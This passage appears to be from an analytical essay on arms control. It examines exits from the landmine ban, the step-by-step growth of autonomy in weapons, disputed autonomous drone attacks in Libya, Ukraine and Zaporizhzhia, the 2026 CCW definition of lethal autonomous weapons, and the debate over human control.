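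President Zelensky signed a decree in June 2025 on withdrawing from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, but in July Ukraine instead sent the UN a one-sentence notice (2025) that it was suspending the convention under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* finds that Ukraine appears to have relied only on a fundamental change of circumstances. This is hard to argue for a treaty on weapons of war that includes a rule for states already at war. Ukraine also cannot easily argue that Russia broke the treaty first, since Russia never joined it.

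In December 2025 the other parties declared that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Their legal position is strong, but it leaves Ukraine bound by a rule that its invader never accepted, while neighbours at peace were free to leave. UN News (2025) reports signs of Ukrainian mine use in 2024–25, some of it apparently by drone. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) says researchers have since found that Ukraine was using mines.

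### Broken or abandoned

The five states that left the landmine convention did not dispute its definition. None claimed that its mines were anti-vehicle mines or that self-destruct timers made them acceptable. Germany in 1915 and the United States in 1965 had argued that their gas was not the forbidden kind. The mine ban's clear definition left little room for such arguments, so the five states had to leave openly, with six months' notice and a public explanation. At the treaty's annual meeting that December, the Republic of Lithuania (2025) told the other parties that "humanitarian aspirations cannot substitute for credible defence and deterrence". The meeting expressed "regret" over the withdrawals.

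The line was clear enough, but the states nearest Russia decided it no longer served their interests. Their decision supports the view that military value matters more than wording. It is a weaker test of Schelling's theory, because the tacit limits he describes depend on each side expecting the other to keep them, and Russia was already laying mines on a huge scale. Unlike the Geneva Protocol, which let parties reserve a right to reply in kind to gas, the landmine convention permits no reservations.

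Schelling also warned that breaking one limit can weaken others. The timing is consistent with this, since five countries withdrew from the mine ban within a year of Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions convention, but Russia's invasion could explain all six exits. The departures have not spread far. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the mine ban, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined it. The ban had 162 parties in November 2026.

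The states that left still say they will protect civilians. Lithuania has promised fences, warning signs, records of where it lays mines, and clearance after the fighting. These are conditions on how to use a weapon, like the old rules on bombing, and soldiers would have to follow them under fire.

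## Autonomy in weapons: small steps and no visible first use

Five European states now want landmines back. A landmine explodes without anyone choosing the victim, perhaps years after a soldier buried it. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the ICRC's website, reprints a 2021 article from The Verge in which James Vincent points out that a loose definition of a killer robot would cover a landmine. People who worry about autonomous weapons are usually thinking of something like a drone that searches for people and kills them. But armed forces moved from landmines towards such drones gradually, and most of the steps caused little public argument at the time.

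### How weapons took over targeting

In 1943 both sides in the Battle of the Atlantic introduced torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Allied aircraft dropped theirs where a submarine had just dived. The US Navy called this weapon the Mark 24 mine to hide what it was. German submarines fired theirs mainly at escort ships. The German torpedoes could follow the wrong noise and even turn back on the submarine that had launched them, so crews had orders to dive as soon as they fired. Within weeks Allied escorts were towing noisemakers to draw the torpedoes away.

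The American CAPTOR, in service from 1979, was a mine that held a homing torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water. It listened for submarines, ignored surface ships, and released the torpedo when a submarine came near.

Militaries automated targeting in other weapons because people reacted too slowly. A ship may have only seconds to stop a sea-skimming missile. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy began to install in 1980, can detect, track and fire at fast incoming objects without input from the crew. Aegis, a larger system that controls a warship's long-range missiles, has a similar automatic mode, though crews normally use modes that require a person's approval. In February 1991 Iraq fired missiles towards the American battleship *Missouri*, which released clouds of metal strips as a decoy. A Phalanx on a nearby frigate fired at the decoy and hit the *Missouri*.

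Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air defences. Operators launch it from the ground into an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles for up to nine hours, and if it detects a radar, it dives into it. The long wait matters because crews often switch their radars off to avoid such attacks.

The most recent step was a response to radio jamming in Ukraine. A pilot picks out a vehicle on a screen, software tracks its image, and the drone completes the attack even if jamming cuts the link. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fail-safe and distinguishes it from weapons that make the final choice of target themselves, within limits that people have set.

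The table shows what a person still decides when each weapon works automatically.

| Weapon | Target type | Area | Time of attack | Individual target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine | Roughly | Yes | No | No |
| Acoustic torpedo (1943) | Yes | Yes | To within minutes | Usually |
| CAPTOR mine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Phalanx | Yes | Yes | Only when to switch it on | No |
| Aegis | Yes | Yes | Only when to switch it on | No |
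| Harpy | Yes | Yes | To within hours | No |
| Drone that finishes an attack after jamming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pilot who uses the newest weapon in the table has more to decide than the person who lays the oldest, so human choice does not shrink steadily from the top to the bottom.

### Why the sequence has no natural stopping place

The most obvious gap is in the last column, between choosing an individual target and choosing only a type of target. It might have made a good limit, but mines had crossed it long before anyone worried about AI, and navies are unlikely to give up their defences against missiles. Once a limit allows these weapons, its supporters have to answer "If not here, where?", the question Schelling's negotiator faced.

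Each new weapon also closely resembles an accepted one. The Harpy is much like an older radar-seeking missile, except that it can wait for a target. A drone that looks for tanks is much like a Harpy with a camera. Wood and colleagues list anti-radar, anti-tank and anti-ship missiles that already select their own targets, and conclude that the capability is not new. According to *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), people in the 1990s already described target-seeking artillery submunitions as autonomous or based on artificial intelligence. The cluster munitions convention later exempted submunitions of this kind.

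Several properties of weapons have changed at once, and not always in the same direction. They include what the weapon attacks, how far it can move, how long it waits, how well its sensors tell targets from everything else, and whether anyone can call it off. A mine waits for years but stays in place. A Harpy searches a large area but reacts only to radar. Phalanx can fire at an aircraft with people on board, but a crew member can switch it off. States therefore have no single scale for setting a maximum. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes autonomy as a spectrum and finds no accepted benchmark for calling a weapon fully autonomous.

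Even the difference between following a target and choosing one can depend on a software setting, with no obvious place to draw the line. Suppose a pilot marks a truck for a drone to attack, and jamming then cuts the link. The truck passes behind a farmhouse, and a truck comes out on the other side. The drone's software compares it with the stored image and gives the match a score. If the drone attacks only when the score is above 95 per cent, it will nearly always finish the attack the pilot ordered. At 60 per cent, it will sometimes hit a different truck. At 30 per cent, it may attack almost any truck it finds, and the pilot has in effect chosen only a type of target, as the Harpy's operators do.

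An enemy could not see that setting anyway. Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher who studies drones, told The Verge that autonomy is "a matter of programming", and that a drone attacking by itself looks the same as one under manual control. The same is true of older weapons. When the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the captain had authorised the shot, but nobody on shore could have known that by watching the missile.

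Software is also easy to change and copy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that an update can greatly expand what a weapon does a week after an army buys it, while procurement rules are written for weapons that stay much the same. Small teams can try to write such software with commercial tools. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had stopped a Russian group from using its coding tool to develop a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). The announcement is evidence that the group tried to build such a weapon, but not that it succeeded.

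### Small steps with different ends

The first and last weapons in such a series can still differ morally and legally, even if no exact point separates them. A gun that shoots at missiles approaching a warship is very different from a swarm of drones released over a town to kill anyone who looks like a soldier, however many intermediate weapons engineers could build.

Kallenborn points out that a Harpy will not mistake a child walking down a street for an air-defence battery, because the child does not carry a powerful radar, but image-recognition software might well mistake the child for a soldier. In a 2021 statement reprinted by Rešlová, the ICRC observed that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, under close supervision and in places without civilians. A weapon used without any of those restrictions would differ greatly from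 accepted practice, even if each change leading to it had been small.

Governments have also enforced limits on quantities that vary continuously, such as the speed of cars and, under the Spratt–Furse amendment, the yield of new nuclear weapons. Regulation is therefore possible without a gap in the scale, though it is much harder to settle on a tacit limit.

A written limit needs something the other side can check. Even a very small nuclear explosion leaves radioactive traces, but a drone strike leaves the same crater whether the drone or its pilot chose the target.

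### Libya, 2020

The first widely reported claim that an autonomous weapon had attacked people came from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country. In March 2020 Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish help, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

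These few sentences in a 548-page report attracted little attention until the end of May 2021, more than a year after the offensive began. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) was typical of the coverage, though it acknowledged that nobody knew whether the attack had killed anyone. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, went further and treated the use of autonomous weapons there as established.

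The panel had good grounds for concluding that Turkey had sent Kargu-2s to Libya in breach of the embargo, but it did not describe a particular autonomous attack, with a date, a place and a victim. It said that piloted drones "or" autonomous weapons had engaged Haftar's troops, without specifying which. It also said that the weapons did not require a data link, but an operator may still have been using one. The Verge took a later phrase in the report, "significant casualties", to refer to the troops, but it refers to their Pantsir air-defence systems.

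The panel was also poorly placed to find out. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* notes that the war and the pandemic forced the panel to work mostly from a distance, using testimony and social media. It is hard to see how anyone without equipment to intercept radio signals could have shown that the drones were not using any.

Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said nobody knew whether it had. The offensive also involved howitzers and rocket launchers, so it would have been difficult to attribute any death to one type of weapon. The manufacturer, STM, advertised machine learning that could respond to vehicles and people, but its chief executive later told Nikkei Asia that the drone could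 not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Both statements served the company's interests. McDonald's caution seems justified, because the Kargu-2 was very probably in Libya but the evidence that it chose its own human targets there is weak.

### Near Bakhmut, 2024

The second claim is more specific but comes from one man. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said that Ukrainian forces had tested fully autonomous drones against Russian troops about two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. He said ten quadcopters flew to a chosen area and switched to "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked whatever they found.

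The drones sent back no video, so operators checked the results afterwards with piloted drones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". People had chosen the area and the moment of launch, but they had apparently not limited the type of target within that area, since Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they saw. On his account, this test left less to human choice than the Harpy does.

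All the public evidence of autonomy is therefore testimony. According to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, Kokhanovskyy says he knows of the test first-hand, though his present company took no part in it. He sells drones, and a story about their deadliness is good advertising. But the story also embarrassed his government, which prohibits drones from selecting human targets without a person involved in the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably will not.

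ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the claim as a manufacturer's assertion, while Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) states it as fact and says that at least two soldiers died. Kokhanovskyy's story is plausible, since the technology existed and he had little reason to invent a test that broke his country's rules. But without video, it is hard to establish what killed two people whose bodies were found afterwards by a piloted drone, especially on a front line under constant fire.

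### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

The third case has the best evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone towards the station, where its software was to find and attack a propane tank. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and blew up.

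Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out several reasons Ukrainian investigators gave for calling the drone autonomous. It was one of a group of about six Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing aircraft, and none was transmitting radio signals. They carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Officials said the module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code listing the kinds of object it would attack.

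The claim that the drone selected its own target rests mainly on the code, which Ukrainian experts have examined and outsiders have not. The missing antenna and the radio silence indicate that nobody was steering, but the same is true of many cruise missiles, which fly to coordinates people chose in advance. The computer could have served only for navigation. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, but the published article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Ukraine has an obvious interest in the story, though the physical evidence makes this case much stronger than the one in Libya.

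It is less clear that autonomous targeting caused the deaths. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system had killed civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that the attack crossed a dangerous threshold. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", which makes it hard to say who intended the deaths. But the operators had also selected the petrol station, and the drone killed people because it failed to avoid a building. A missile aimed at the same tanks could have gone astray in the same way. In the table's terms, the operators decided the type of target, the area and roughly the time, about as much as a Harpy's operators decide.

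### Compared with Ypres and Hiroshima

At Ypres, thousands of soldiers saw or breathed the chlorine, Allied governments knew of it within hours, and the British used gas themselves five months later. President Truman announced the atomic bomb sixteen hours after it exploded over Hiroshima, and Japanese scientists confirmed within days what it was, though Japan had no atomic bomb to use in return. Hiroshima broke no established limit on nuclear use, but the attack and its date were public knowledge, so Johnson could later count the years since then in which countries had refrained from nuclear attacks.

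The starting point for such a count is uncertain for autonomous weapons. It could be Zaporizhzhia in 2026, the Bakhmut test in 2024 or Libya in 2020, or even the torpedoes of 1943 or mines if the definition is read literally. The claim about Libya took about a year to become public, and the claim about Bakhmut took about two. Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar would have seen quadcopters much like those that attacked them every day, so Russia had no reason to think that Ukraine had crossed a line, and no specific act to respond to.

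The Zaporizhzhia case became public in seven weeks, soon enough for a response, but Ukraine had no agreed limit to enforce. Ukraine was also testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. So none of the three cases was the kind of open first breach that Schelling described.

The shorter delay suggests that regular use would be hard to hide. Cheap drones often fail to explode, and each dud may leave a computer for the other side to examine. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the July attack. But a missing antenna and unencrypted code helped the investigators, and Russia could easily change both. Investigators would learn much less from a drone with an ordinary radio, an autonomous mode and encrypted software.

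## The attempt in Geneva to define an autonomous weapon

After the Zaporizhzhia attack Ukraine had no agreed limit to invoke, partly because governments had not settled which weapons such a limit would cover. They had been discussing the question in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that includes the protocol on blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has handled most of the discussion. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed the definition among the group's main disagreements and thought the group might not resolve them. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report that contains a definition.

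### What governments had meant by the word

The United States has the broadest of the well-known national definitions. Under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The directive does not apply to mines, and it has a separate "semi-autonomous" category for weapons meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. This version dates from January 2023, and Sari (2026), a working paper by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, still cites it. The broad definition does little to constrain the Pentagon, because the directive sets out how officials approve such weapons and does not forbid them.

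Britain once set a far higher threshold. Its defence ministry reserved the term for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction" (quoted in Surf Wiki). No existing weapon could do that, so Britain could say it had no autonomous weapons and did not plan to build any. The definition left out the Harpy and every other weapon that picks targets by matching a sensor reading to a stored pattern. The ministry later stopped using it, and in 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the government for having no working definition.

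France promised to give up only "fully" autonomous weapons, which would operate outside human control and the chain of command. It kept the right to develop "partially" autonomous ones, which could include most of the weapons that worry campaigners.

In 2018 China published a list of five features, which it later used to describe "unacceptable" weapons. Such a weapon would be lethal, act without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. If a weapon needs all five, as the list seems to imply, adding an off switch would make it acceptable. A ban on this basis would restrain almost nobody, because commanders have little use for a weapon they cannot stop and the law already forbids indiscriminate ones.

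### Paragraph 25

The GGE's report sets out "elements" of a possible instrument, and paragraph 25 describes the weapons they would cover. Other elements would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest, so a weapon could meet the description and still be legal. Delegates called the paragraph a "working characterization" to stress that they could revise it.

The table compares it with the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

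| Element | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | Weapons and components in a "functionally integrated combination" | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| What it does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Lethality | Only in the name | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
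| Human role | No intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |
| Targets set in advance | Setting target parameters does not take a weapon out | The same, but choosing a specific target or group does |
| Non-lethal use | Does not take a weapon out | Does not take a weapon out |

The parts of an autonomous weapon can be in separate machines. Russia wanted the text to cover systems whose launchers, sensors and command posts are separate units, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on the morning of 31 August. Israel worried that the phrase "functionally integrated" would cover outside equipment that only supplied a weapon with information. The United States also rejected the phrase, so the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador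 Robert in den Bosch, replaced it with the simpler "operating together".

The phrase "is capable of" defines a weapon by what it can do. Israel and India preferred "designed to", and Israel pointed out that earlier CCW protocols define weapons by their design. China proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". That would probably have left out weapons built to destroy tanks or radars, even though their crews would die too. Norway objected that design intent was "a very fickle thing to prove". In den Bosch, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, gave the example of the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be an excellent anti-tank gun.

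Shortly before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he said that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, and that neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose.

Inspectors therefore need not prove what a weapon's designers intended, as they would under the blinding-laser protocol. But a weapon's capability can be just as hard to establish when it depends on software. A quadcopter whose software can hunt alone has the capability that the paragraph describes, while an identical one without that software does not, and an inspector could tell the two apart only by examining the code. (Even the first quadcopter falls outside the paragraph in an attack where its pilot has chosen the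 specific target, because of a separate exclusion.)

Under the wording "identifying, selecting, and engaging", a system must be able to do all three to count as an autonomous weapon. Norway called this a big concession, because it had wanted identification to be an alternative rather than an additional condition. South Africa suggested "positively identify", to build some reliability into the definition. Norway replied that a weapon that identifies targets badly is more worrying than one that identifies them well, and that the South African wording might have left the less reliable weapon outside the definition.

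Russia, the United States, India, Israel and South Korea all wanted the main sentence to mention lethality. Panama asked whether a weapon would still count if a civilian it attacked lost a limb but survived. Switzerland suggested "with force" and Brazil "physical force", but In den Bosch told delegates he needed "lethal" to get consensus. On 31 August he had argued against wording that described a result, because nobody knows the result until the weapon has been used. The final text does describe a result, "loss of life", and avoids that problem only because the words "is capable of" make the test whether a weapon could kill, not whether it did. A sub-paragraph confirms that a system able to kill still counts when it only injures people or damages objects.

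In the December draft, "without intervention" applied to the execution of the three tasks. The final text drops that qualification, and neither version defines intervention. An operator who watches a screen and could stop an attack, but does not, has arguably not intervened. The American directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous, but paragraph 25 leaves this case to interpretation.

### Targets chosen in advance

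People always decide something before a weapon acts, so negotiators had to say which decisions exclude it from the definition. Sub-paragraph (a) covers a weapon even if a human being has set "potential targets or characteristics thereof", for instance by programming it to attack tanks. It excludes the weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen the specific target or "specific group of targets".

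The problem was the word "group". The Red Cross had called an earlier draft "workable and principled" in a working paper, ICRC (2026), but it feared that a group could mean tanks in general. Pakistan pointed out that armies usually define groups by their characteristics, so the second sentence might negate the first. In den Bosch's recorded understanding mostly answers these concerns. It says that a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class and the system picks targets within it, the system still falls within the definition. Norway had given an example on 1 September, according to that day's United Nations transcript, in which a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a certain road is a specific group but enemy combatants scattered across a battlefield are not.

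Brazil raised a harder problem, the time between launch and attack. A missile that reaches its target within minutes arrives in roughly the situation its operators expected, but a weapon that searches for a chosen target for days may find it parked beside a school. In den Bosch tried requiring the personnel to determine "the moment of engagement" as well. Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text, but Singapore and India objected that operators cannot know the exact moment even for torpedoes and cruise missiles. China added that some weapons have waited for their victims since the First World War. Britain suggested "circumstances" instead of "moment", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". The understanding In den Bosch recorded on 4 September covered only who had chosen the targets.

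### Sari's objection

Sari calls the paragraph a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, October 2026). His main criticism is of the phrase "operating together". He argues that the older phrase covered only components that a weapon needed to work. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the older phrase the station was not part of the weapon.

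"Operating together" is looser. Sari describes a network in which one sensor spots a possible target, software elsewhere confirms it, and whichever launcher is best placed fires. The next attack may use a different sensor and launcher, so nobody could list the weapon's parts in advance, and a sensor might count as part of the weapon merely because it could contribute. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, and they might have to extend those reviews to radars and databases that are not themselves weapons. Sari doubts that such breadth was intended, though he does not regard it as necessarily a flaw.

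When In den Bosch introduced the new wording, he said that it meant the same as the old and avoided a term that delegations understood differently. Sari questions whether the two mean the same, since engineers integrate components on purpose, while equipment can operate together more or less by chance.

I think Sari is right that the new phrase is wider, but his most literal reading goes too far. In the paragraph, the capability belongs to the combination, so a radar that can only detect things is not an autonomous weapon by itself. It is unclear when the radar becomes part of one. Australia told the group that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that feed information to an autonomous weapon, but that was one delegation's understanding.

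Türkiye's position makes the breadth matter less, at least for now. Its delegate put on record that paragraph 25 is "descriptive" and leaves future understandings open, and that the elements as a whole create no new legal obligations. The point about paragraph 25 is hardly controversial, since Pakistan, which wanted a much stronger outcome, had also stressed that the paragraph neither prohibits nor permits anything.

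### Five systems

The table applies the paragraph to an anti-vehicle mine and to four systems that range from a ship's gun to a computer program.

| System | Identifies, selects and engages by itself | People have chosen the specific target | Within paragraph 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Depends on the fuze | No | Unclear |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | No | Very probably |
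| Harpy | Yes | Usually not | Usually |
| Drone that finishes an attack after jamming | Engages, and may re-select | Yes | Usually not |
| Software that only recommends targets | No, it cannot engage | A person decides | Not by itself |

A simple anti-vehicle mine explodes under anything heavy enough. That hardly counts as identifying a target, although a lawyer could argue that it does because the fuze sorts objects by weight. Some newer mines compare sounds and vibrations with those of a vehicle, which is identification in a fairly ordinary sense. China argued that the talks should leave out long-established weapons that other rules already govern, but the paragraph's main sentence makes no exception for older weapons.

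Phalanx shows the effect of defining weapons by what they can do rather than what they were designed to do. The US Navy built it to shoot down missiles, so a definition based on purpose might have left it out. Paragraph 25 very probably covers it, because it can also hit a crewed aircraft. Czechia warned against automatically including defences of this kind. Norway thought including them would do no harm, because they raise few concerns about human control and the rules could be made more lenient for them.

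The Harpy normally meets the definition, because its operators choose only a type of target and an area. But if they launch it to destroy a particular battery they have already located, the second sentence of sub-paragraph (a) seems to exclude it. The same weapon would then be autonomous in one attack and not in another. This fits awkwardly with a definition based on capability, since the Harpy can do the same things in both attacks.

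A drone that finishes an attack on a truck its pilot has marked should fall outside the definition, because a person chose the specific target. But if the software setting is loose enough, the drone may attack a different truck. It is unclear whether the exclusion depends on what the pilot chose or on what the setting allowed.

Software that only recommends targets cannot engage anything, so on its own it falls outside the description in paragraph 25. If an army connects it to a weapon that fires on its recommendations without waiting for anyone's approval, the two together meet the description. A system in which an officer approves each recommendation within seconds lies between these cases. Formally the officer intervenes, and paragraph 25 sets no standard for how carefully the officer must do so. Other paragraphs of the report deal with human judgement and control.

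### The Review Conference

The report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide what the group should do next. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, 66 of them CCW parties. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final version did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to start from.

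JURIST reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol, and that campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States, Russia and other military powers opposed a treaty mandate, and under the consensus rule their opposition was enough to block it. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, already covers these weapons.

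On 21 November the conference settled for a two-year mandate. The GGE will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after the drafting is finished whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

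### Definition or will

Agreement on the definition in paragraph 25 did not lead to treaty talks, which suggests that the lack of a definition had not been the main obstacle. The objections that followed were hardly about the definition. In September, at a preparatory meeting covered in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia, which had joined the consensus on the definition, welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could bring humanitarian advantages.

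The last days of drafting also suggest that some delegations could accept a broad description of the weapons more easily than an obligation not to make some of them. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, In den Bosch said he had deleted this paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" risked weakening existing law. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

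However, it is easier to agree on a definition that has no legal consequences. Norway accepted the relationship between the two sentences of sub-paragraph (a) as "constructive ambiguity" to sort out later. If a treaty banned weapons that meet the definition and attack people, governments would care a great deal whether the ban covered a drone that re-selects its target. Some of the disagreements about wording were also disagreements about whether to restrict the weapons, since a state that wants to keep a weapon has a reason to prefer a definition that leaves it out.

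Lack of will was therefore the larger obstacle in 2026, but the definition may become a serious one if states get close to agreeing on binding rules. States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. They would still have to settle the unclear cases. The United States and Russia could not veto the treaty, but they would not be bound by it.

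## Human control: a vague standard or a set of fixed limits

Paragraph 25 only describes autonomous weapons, so most governments in Geneva want to limit them by requiring human control. They could write this requirement as a rule with fixed numbers, such as the longest time a weapon may search for targets on its own, or as a standard that leaves people to judge each case.

### When it pays to decide in advance

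The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), treated this choice as an economic question. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at "excessive" speed is a standard. Legislators who write a speed limit decide how fast is too fast once, before anyone drives. Under the standard, every driver has to guess, and a court has to decide in each case that reaches it.

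In a simplified version of the argument, suppose that a rule takes D more hours to write than a standard and saves s hours each time somebody applies it. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of uses, n, is large enough that

n × s > D.

If a rule takes 10,000 extra hours to write and saves 5 hours per use, it makes up the extra time after 2,000 uses. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and varies little from case to case, and standards suit the rest. Kaplow also expected people to follow rules more reliably, because finding out what a rule requires takes less effort.

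Attack drones are a difficult case for this test. Armies launch them in huge numbers, which favours rules. But they use them in settings as different as seas, deserts and cities, and the software changes so quickly that a carefully drafted numerical limit might soon be out of date.

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) focuses on the mistakes that rules cause. A restaurant that bans dogs because they bother the diners will turn away a quiet dog and admit a screaming child. The ban covers too much and too little, because being a dog is only a rough sign of being a nuisance. The owner could tell the staff to make exceptions whenever the ban does not serve its purpose, but Schauer points out that the restaurant would then hardly have a rule at all. Kaplow answered that a more detailed rule can be more accurate, for instance by setting lower speed limits for rain or darkness. That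 may work for a written treaty, but two enemies are unlikely to arrive at the same detailed rule without talking.

International humanitarian law already uses both fixed rules and vague standards. The ban on blinding lasers is a rule, while proportionality is a standard. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the expected military advantage, and no treaty gives a number for "excessive". In the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, stresses that the test is what the attackers expected from the information reasonably available to them, not what the attack did. As a result, people who inspect the damage afterwards often cannot tell whether the attack was lawful.

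### From "meaningful" to "control and human judgment"

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out cases where a person presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what they are attacking. The phrase spread quickly because diplomats needed no technical training to understand it, and governments with very different policies could all support it while nobody had settled what it required. The Red Cross was still using it in November 2026.

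The American wording is a few months older. In November 2012 the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the GGE, the United States said the appropriate level could differ from one weapon or battle to another. It preferred "judgment" to "control" because an operator might control every function of a weapon and still approve its suggestions by reflex. The argument is good, but it also suits a country that wants weapons nobody controls after launch.

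The GGE's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", included the noun each camp wanted and replaced "meaningful" with a term close to the American "appropriate". The duty attached to the phrase became weaker. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the draft of November 2024 would have prohibited weapons that operated without such control and judgement. In the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, control and judgement were only "needed" to ensure that the use of the weapons complied with international law.

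In March 2026 the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations objected that this would not protect civilians. At the final session, delegates compromised by reversing the order of the nouns. The text now refers to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly applies to "control".

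In the United Nations transcript of that debate, Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase suggested that somebody must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Britain argued that human control is only one of several kinds of control an army needs. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the old word order but could accept the new one, in Greece's case because the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

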